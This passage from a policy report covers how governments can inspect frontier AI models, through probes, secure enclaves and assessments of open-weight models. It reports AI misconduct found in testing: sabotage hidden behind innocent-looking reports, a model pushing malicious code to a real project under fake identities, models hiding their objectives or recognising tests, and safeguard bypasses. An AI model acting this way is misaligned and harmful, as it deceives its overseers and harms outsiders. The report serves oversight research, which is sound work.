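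The manipulation task simulated a dishonest developer, such as a company that secretly returns its hiring program's rating of one applicant when an inspector asks about another. The researchers built 1,500 classifiers and swapped their answers in this way, choosing replacements that reversed the decision but looked equally confident. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

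With access to only the final decision, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the score behind the decision added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it kept traces of the real input that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model but could not make up for a lack of access.

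In the lie detection task, the researchers used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. (The numbers give their size in billions of weights.) Each model had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to lie. The probe had to pick out the lies, and its average scores show how access and data worked together:

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
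|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts than a probe without that access did with 3,000. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. A company might therefore be able to give an inspector one layer and keep the rest private. But the amount of access needed varied between models. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model where deeper layers kept improving the score.

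The probes scored much lower on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing on one new kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. More training data often lowered scores on new lies slightly, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. The 0.98 in the table is therefore not a reliable guide for an inspector worried about kinds of deception that nobody has seen before.

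The fairness and manipulation results also come from models far simpler than a frontier model. Each classifier took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters, compared with billions in the language models. It could not write text, use tools or notice that someone was testing it. The probes learned from more than 1,000 classifiers for which the researchers knew the right answers, whereas a real inspector may have only one model and no known answers to learn from. None of the tasks involved looking for a dangerous ability. The researchers also did not test what an auditor gains by retraining a model or reading its training data, which are among the methods Casper and colleagues most wanted.

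The experiment does show that no single level of access suits every inspection. If a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals, an inspector checking for unfair treatment could reasonably accept more queries instead, but one who suspects the developer of substituting answers could not.

### Finding a hidden objective

Access to training data and weights seems to have made the difference in an "auditing game" that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to produce whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would reward, including that system's mistakes, and not to disclose this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Goyal and colleagues note that teams found the objective through access to the weights and training data, while the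 team limited to an interface did not find it.

All three teams with the deeper access succeeded, which is encouraging. But only one team worked without it, and that team may have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show whether either alone would have been enough. The game is still closer to a government's problem than the classifier experiments are, because the investigators did not know in advance what they were looking for.

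### Models that recognise tests

Output tests can also mislead inspectors, because a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better during tests. Sending more prompts does not help if the model recognises them all as tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than two earlier models but mentioned them less often, according to UK AISI figures in Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on the model. It mentioned being tested in 2.3% of UK AISI's simulated interactions, compared with about 11% for the earlier models. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

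Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of the same model, but the model often produced text saying that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. So even a capable evaluator with access to an unreleased model can fail to produce a result.

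An inspector who can see a model's internal activity may find signs that it recognises a test, even when the transcripts show none. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models. They measured how each model's activity differed between prompts saying it was talking to a real user and prompts saying it was talking to an evaluator, then used that difference to separate ordinary chat requests from test questions. In every model, at least one layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the few that did had little connection with the internal signal. Test questions are also written differently from ordinary chats, so part of the signal may reflect their style.

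Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that behaviour changes little when reasoning models say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links in open models between detecting a test and acting on it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that, on one set of tasks, 11 of 15 models mentioned testing less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such counts are only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it. The evidence that models recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they behave differently as a result.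 But an inspector with black-box access has no good way to tell whether a particular model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* shows how this affects a real inspection. The institute tested Mythos Preview and three other Claude models in 297 scenarios where they worked as researchers inside an AI company. None of them began to sabotage the work. Even if each scenario counted as a random, independent trial, 297 trials without sabotage would still be consistent with a sabotage rate of about 1%. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so UK AISI warned that the results should be interpreted cautiously.

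UK AISI then gave the models work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time. In 65% of those cases, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user, typically because it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless. Inspectors who saw only the final messages could have missed this mismatch. Access to the model's written reasoning exposed it, even though such access reveals much less than access to the weights.

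### Three kinds of access

An inspector can have excellent access to a model and still lack the documents or the time to use it well. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate model access from information about the model and from the length of the evaluation. Information covers the training data, the way the developer will deploy the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. They define three levels:

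| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including word probabilities and some retraining | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

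All three levels assume at least 20 working days, the period that is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed-weight model.

Grey-box access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a request with one particular dangerous sentence. A black-box inspector would have to ask about 30,000 times to be 95% sure of seeing it. An inspector who can see the model's word probabilities can multiply them to calculate the chance directly. This works only for wording the inspector has thought of, and the model might express the same idea in many other ways.

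One kind of access can partly make up for another. If the developer allows only a week for the inspection, word probabilities let the inspector learn more from each query, but the inspector probably won't have time to read a thousand pages of documents. Charnock and colleagues doubt that any kind of access can fully replace another. For instance, even an inspector who has the complete training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor from the model's outputs. Goyal and colleagues found more scope for substitution, but they studied narrow tasks and substituted queries and computing power for access, rather than one kind of access for another.

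### How much to trust the company

Brundage and colleagues start instead with how confident an auditor should be in the conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels apply to a whole company. At the lowest level, the auditor trusts most of what the company says, and at the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
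|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take great skill to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the computer chips | Several million dollars a year |
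| 4. Very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced visits by several teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor could state that three weeks of testing through an interface found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, check that staff had followed the release rules, and confirm that the model being examined was the one customers were using. Level 4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

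Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but might become so during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. If these are roughly right, the American testing centre's entire $10 million allocation would pay for at most about ten level 2 audits a year. The allocation is small compared with what a developer spends on a frontier model, and it would not be enough if the centre had to examine every major release.

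### Matching access to the question

A government can avoid paying for access it doesn't need, and avoid trusting an answer that its access can't support, by deciding first what it wants to know. These are the least demanding forms of access likely to give a useful answer, assuming the inspector has enough time:

| Question | Least access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public product usually refuse harmful requests? | Black-box access to the product, with realistic prompts | Rare failures and new attacks may not appear |
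| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box access and many representative queries | The result applies only to people like those in the sample |
| Can the model carry out a particular dangerous task? | Black-box access to a version with safeguards off, plus suitable tools | Success proves that it can; failure doesn't prove that it can't |
| Could someone bring out a dormant ability by retraining the model? | Permission to retrain it, on the developer's servers if necessary | Someone else may find a better training method |
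| How likely is a particular dangerous answer? | Grey-box access to word probabilities | The inspector has to think of the wording |
| Is the model lying? | Written reasoning and at least one hidden layer | Detectors may fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Internal activity, plus records of real use for comparison | A signal of recognition doesn't prove that behaviour changed |
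| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Weights and training data | Finding nothing doesn't prove that there is none |
| Did the company follow its own release rules? | Internal records and staff interviews; no access to the model | Records can be incomplete or misleading |
| Is the company hiding a model or a training run? | Continuous access to computing records, with hardware checks if deliberate fraud is a concern | The methods for the strongest checks are not ready |

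## Can a model be inspected without exposing secrets or causing harm?

The developer and the government both have secrets to protect during an inspection. The developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, while the government wants to protect its test questions. Some of these are classified, like the American benchmark of cyber abilities, and a detailed question about nerve agents could reveal what officials know about making them. Even a harmless question loses its value if it ends up in training data. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model trained on the test questions to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance.

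For a long time, one side had to risk exposing its secrets. Either the developer sent its weights to the evaluator or the evaluator sent its questions to the developer, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with data that its users can't see. Evaluators who sent Google their questions relied on contracts and the company's promise not to record the questions.

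### Four places to run a test

An inspector can question a model over the internet, work in a supervised room at the developer's offices, run a copy on government computers, or use a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a computation without showing its contents to the machine's owner. Each arrangement requires a different kind of trust:

| Arrangement | What the developer has to trust | What the inspector has to trust |
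|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | That the inspector won't leak dangerous answers or use them to train a rival model | That the developer won't keep the questions, and is running the right model |
| Supervised room | That the inspector won't carry secrets out, on a device or from memory | That the developer isn't recording the session, and has set up the right model |
| Copy on government computers | That officials will protect the weights and use them only for the inspection | That the developer has handed over the right model |
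| Secure enclave | The processor, the service that checks it, and the program both sides approved | The same things, and that the developer has loaded the right model |

A remote interface is the easiest form of access to arrange, and the weights never leave the company. Inspectors can go beyond black-box tests if the developer also sends internal information, such as word probabilities, or retrains the model at their request.

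The developer can show an inspector the weights in a supervised room without letting anyone take them away. The FRONTIER Act would let companies insist on a similar arrangement for auditors. But officials would be reluctant to type classified questions into a company's computer, and the staff supervising the visit could learn a good deal from what the inspector chose to examine.

Senator Warner's bill would instead send the weights to the NSA, which could test them in private. This protects the test questions well, but it gives thieves a second place to steal the weights. The government also needs enough processors and engineers to run the model. An American developer might accept this arrangement with its own government but refuse it to every other government.

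### How an enclave evaluation works

Suppose a government has 500 secret questions about attacking power grids, and a developer has an unreleased model. The procedure that OpenMined has tested would go roughly like this:

1. The developer supplies a dummy model and the government supplies dummy questions. An inspector uses them to write a program that asks the questions, marks the answers and produces a score.
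2. Both sides read the program and the rules about who will receive the results, and then sign their approval. They have to read it carefully, because a program with a hidden flaw could copy the weights or the questions into its output.
3. The enclave starts and proves what software it is running, a step called attestation. The processor calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the approved program. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The processor signs the fingerprints with a key built into the hardware, and a separate service checks the signature.
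4. If the fingerprints match the ones both sides expected, the developer sends its weights in encrypted form and the government sends its questions the same way. The enclave decrypts them inside its protected memory.
5. The program runs and releases only the agreed result, for example that the model answered 310 of the 500 questions correctly.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

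Secrecy depends as much on which results the parties agree to release as on the encryption. A score of 310 reveals little, but 500 full answers about attacking power grids might be as sensitive as the questions.

### What the pilots achieved

In 2024 OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as the first practical two-organisation test of the enclave in NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI. Neither side used a real secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions.

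With everyone on a call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest went on writing the test and getting people to approve it. The enclave slows a processor by less than 5%, according to a measurement that Trask and colleagues cite. This was a very easy case, with only five questions and a public model. A developer's lawyers and security staff would probably need much longer than half an hour to approve a program that would handle its newest weights.

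The pilot also left some problems unsolved. The evaluator could see the model's entire design, which the developer of a closed-weight model would want to hide. Participants faced so much technical detail that they asked for a simple sign that the enclave was genuine, like the padlock in a web browser. A frontier model also needs many processors working together, and the pattern of communication between them could reveal something about the model even if every message is encrypted.

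The first test with real secrets followed in 2026, when Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller closed-weight models, into enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI tested the model with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses, so the partners call the evaluations "double-blind". Government testers and a major developer can therefore use the method when both have secrets to protect. The announcements from OpenMined and Google DeepMind give no figures for speed, cost or failed runs, so it is hard to judge how much easier the process has become since 2024.

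Google's ownership of both the model and the cloud also matters. Trask and colleagues argue that nobody has to trust an enclave's host, because attestation would expose any change to the software. But they mention that earlier secure chips had weaknesses, some of which attackers could exploit by making the hardware malfunction or observing side effects such as timing. A company with its own engineers in the data centre is well placed to try this. Nothing suggests that Google did, but an inspector who seriously suspected a developer of cheating should ask for the enclave to be somewhere else.

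On 27 March 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways of testing AI while keeping the model, the data or the questions confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists intellectual property and national security among the reasons for secrecy, and states that the work will inform voluntary standards. It gives no results, and its only example of something to measure is how AI affects workers and productivity, which is very different from testing for cyberattacks on a power grid.

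Double-blind testing would suit some inspections badly even if it became quick and cheap. A developer that can't see which questions produced dangerous answers can't easily fix the cause. UK AISI helped OpenAI improve its safeguards by explaining each weakness at weekly meetings. The simulated networks that UK AISI uses to test hacking would also have to fit inside the enclave or connect to it securely, which is much harder than loading a list of questions.

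### Is it the model that customers use?

Attestation proves which program ran, but the inspector still has to establish that the weights tested are those of the model on sale. A dishonest developer could load a safer version for the test, and even an honest one might change the model afterwards. The version of o1 that the American and British institutes tested in 2024 differed somewhat from the one OpenAI released.

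One solution is for the approved program to also fingerprint the weights it loads and include that fingerprint in the result. After the release, the inspector would compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the servers that customers use. This works only if those servers can also attest to what they are running, or if the developer lets the inspector pick some at random and examine them.

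Changing a single weight changes the model's fingerprint. Developers often round off a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and comparing fingerprints would not distinguish this from substituting a different model. The developer would need to register each new version, and someone would have to decide which changes were large enough to require another test. The product's filters and hidden instructions would need separate fingerprints.

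An inspector without access to the servers can check whether the public product behaves like the model that was tested. Suppose the tested model had a 60% chance of starting its answer to a certain question with "Yes". The inspector asks the public product the same question 400 times and gets "Yes" 200 times instead of the expected 240. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts. The cause might only be a new filter, but the inspector would have good reason to ask the developer about it. A match on one question would prove little, so the inspector would need many questions. The inspector should also use ordinary customer accounts, since a developer that recognised an official one could direct its queries to the version that passed the test.

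### RUSI's scheme for safer access

Enclaves are still experimental, so most outside evaluators will depend on ordinary accounts, supervised rooms and contracts for now. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to work out how dangerous each kind of access is and what precautions it needs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. They identified seven risks:

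- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by someone who has studied it
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

A matrix then rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from asking the model questions to working with the computers it runs on. The scheme matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual precautions, and assigns each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. For instance, an evaluator's account might expire on a set date and give access only to the files the evaluation requires.

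The scheme's most useful feature is that it divides access into smaller parts. It separates reading a model's internals from changing them, so a developer worried about tampering could refuse changes and still allow reading. Without such distinctions, a company can reject all "white-box access" because one part of it is dangerous.

The scheme is less useful to governments. Hurel and colleagues considered only closed-weight models, and only evaluators who are private companies or independent researchers, not government regulators. A contract that lets a developer sue a careless evaluator would be much harder to enforce against an intelligence agency. Google supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily Google's. They also chose not to define "sufficient access", the phrase in the EU's code of practice that evaluators and developers most need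 to agree on. Two sides could accept every rating in the matrix and still disagree about whether the inspector needs to see the weights. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which reports on a May 2026 event, acknowledges that the field still has no shared working definition of access.

### The test that reached real people

The seven risks all concern what people might do with their access, deliberately or by accident. In July 2026 UK AISI found another danger when models it was testing began to act against people uninvolved in the test.

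UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. Each model worked as an agent and had to find a protected piece of data. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it often does, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

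In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then targeted a real open-source software project. It had inferred, without adequate evidence, that the simulated network used the project's code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A member of the public became suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment, and the maintainer rejected it. The model kept trying until the run reached its length limit.

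UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In one case an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real harm to anyone, but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

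#### Why it happened

UK AISI had given the models the internet connection, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. But the models also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so this mistake can't fully explain the behaviour.

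Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI later recreated the situation in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they report that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for believing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less markedly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

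Anthropic did its own investigation and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models attacked much less. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test, XenoSpectrum reports. Records of how the models behave in ordinary use would help settle this.

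UK AISI was not the only tester to make such a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. UK AISI discovered its own incident within days, but through general security monitoring not designed to watch the test.

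#### Safer conditions for testing

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring that can stop a running test, and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its work. The institute now holds that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

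Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, takes a similar approach. It recommends giving agents few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. Telling Mythos 5 to leave outsiders alone might have helped, but testers can't depend on instructions to contain a model when one of the things they are testing is whether it follows them.

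These precautions make tests somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet, but for many tests the loss should be small. For example, UK AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and the test environment could include copies of those they were likely to need. A test of whether a model can deceive people is harder to contain and would need volunteers.

The incident also gives developers a better argument for refusing to supply models with the safeguards off. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to supply those versions only after checking that the test environment is secure. Double-blind testing complicates this, because a developer that can't see a model's responses can't notice when it starts attacking someone. If inspectors ever run agents inside an enclave, the program that both sides approve will have to include the monitoring and be able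 to stop the test by itself.

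## How does inspection change when the weights are public?

Supervised rooms, secure enclaves and confidentiality agreements protect weights that a developer wants to keep private. Once the weights are public, a government can test the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, without asking permission or revealing its questions. But if it finds a problem, the finding mainly helps people prepare, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model might fix or withdraw it.

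### What the weights leave out

CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to inspect GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to customers, and they checked their set-up by reproducing two of the company's published scores. They still relied on Z.ai for some instructions, including a prompt for mathematics questions, without which the model's scores were 5–10% lower.

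An inspector who has the weights has white-box access to the model, but no access to its training data or the company's records. Not having the training data matters even for a simple test of ability. Irregular, a security company, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program. With a list of the training data, testers could choose programs that were not on it.

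According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), outsiders also suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models but could not confirm or rule it out, and the company did not respond.

An inspector also cannot tell from the weights which tests a developer ran. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. The company may have run such tests without publishing the results, or it may never have run them. It also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A government would still have to ask Z.ai what would make it hold back its next model.

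### Safeguards that users can remove

A downloaded model comes without the filters that run on the developer's servers, and anyone who has the weights can change the refusals trained into the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such training as often easy to reverse. A safeguard test on an open-weight model therefore shows only how easily someone could misuse the unaltered model.

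GLM-5.2 did not do very well even on that test. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the cyber and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. These results are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a malicious purpose, since an exploit task need not state one.

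Closed-weight models have weak safeguards too. Far.ai, another research organisation, found hundreds of general-purpose ways to bypass the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed-weight models can fix such weaknesses for every user at once.

Users can also add abilities to an open-weight model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 but gave it longer and more varied training, which made it far better at writing exploits. Another group with enough money and skill could do something similar with published weights, so even a careful assessment of a model can't establish an upper limit on the abilities of later models built from it.

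### What an open-weight developer stands to gain or lose

A company like Z.ai has less to hide from an inspector than Anthropic or OpenAI does, because an evaluator can't leak weights that are already on the internet. Its training data and methods may still be secret, and the data could embarrass the company if it included answers from a competitor's model. But a government can test the model thoroughly without seeing the data or methods.

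Delay is a bigger problem. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 30 days later, which did better on the government's cyber tests. If Z.ai had accepted a 30-day review, the longest that Executive Order 14409 allows, it would have released GLM-5.2 on the same day as Kimi K3.

Z.ai's investors would probably have noticed an inspection result, because the company's share price depends on fast growth. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and its stock market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July, more than 600 times that revenue. Published weights help a company win users quickly, but they also let other companies run the model and sell access to it. If a good inspection result made customers trust GLM-5.2, some of them would buy access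 from those companies instead of Z.ai.

Closed-weight developers can act on an inspector's findings for as long as they offer the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. An open-weight developer such as Z.ai can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone switch to it. Open-weight developers therefore have the most reason to look for problems before release, when doing so is also most burdensome for them. After release, they have no control over what people do with the model, and they can argue that they aren't responsible for versions others have altered.

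Many of the leading open-weight developers are also outside the reach of the governments that want to inspect them. The Commerce Department could pressure Anthropic with export controls in June, but it has no comparable leverage over a company in Beijing that has already published its weights. American companies publish the weights of some models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but keep their most capable models closed.

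### The government assessments

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST. The centre has done so regularly, though it publishes much less about the unreleased American models it tests. These are its main assessments since late 2025:

| Model | Weights published | Findings published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
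| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Similar overall to a model from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Well below the best models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |
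| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

Only the Kimi K3 assessment, which CAISI did jointly with UK AISI, came out before the weights' planned release date. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published a summary nine days later (CAISI, 2026).

An assessment made after the weights are released can still be useful. Companies can use it to judge how soon to expect better attacks, and it can reassure people. CAISI found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own first month.

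#### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the argument over eight months

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models using a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities into points. It then looks for an American model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases.

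DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. Each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, so if DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance. The closest match for DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures put the model only about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's tests partly support the company. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, and came within one percentage point on a fifth. It fell far behind on three others:

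| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software in another language (not public) | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (not public) | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |

One explanation is that DeepSeek's model had seen questions like the public ones in training, so only new questions showed its real ability. Another is that it is weaker at the skills the private tests measure. Outsiders can't settle this from the weights without the training data, and they can't repeat the private tests.

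CAISI's scoring also affects the size of the gap. It gave equal weight to each of five subjects, so the single test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek's model did badly, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. Weighting all nine tests equally would probably give a smaller gap. CAISI is not neutral either, because its job includes advancing American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, which limits how far it could have steered the outcome, whereas DeepSeek picked the tests in its own report. I would trust CAISI's figure more than DeepSeek's, though I wouldn't expect it to be accurate to the nearest month.

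#### Kimi K3: four days early

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, people could use the model only on servers run by others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, which gave defenders four days' notice before the weights were due.

The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20.

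On the simulated office network called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test could not show whether the success was luck or something an attacker could repeat at will. It did show that the model could attack a small, badly defended network from start to finish if someone gave it a way in, and that the safeguards did not stop it from trying.

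UK AISI and CAISI called their work preliminary. It was good enough to support a warning, but it would have been weak evidence for stopping the release, which neither government had the power to do. The institutes had run no biology tests, and nobody had yet been able to examine the weights.

#### GLM-5.3

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their own simulated attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, but never got past Claude models that had their safeguards on.

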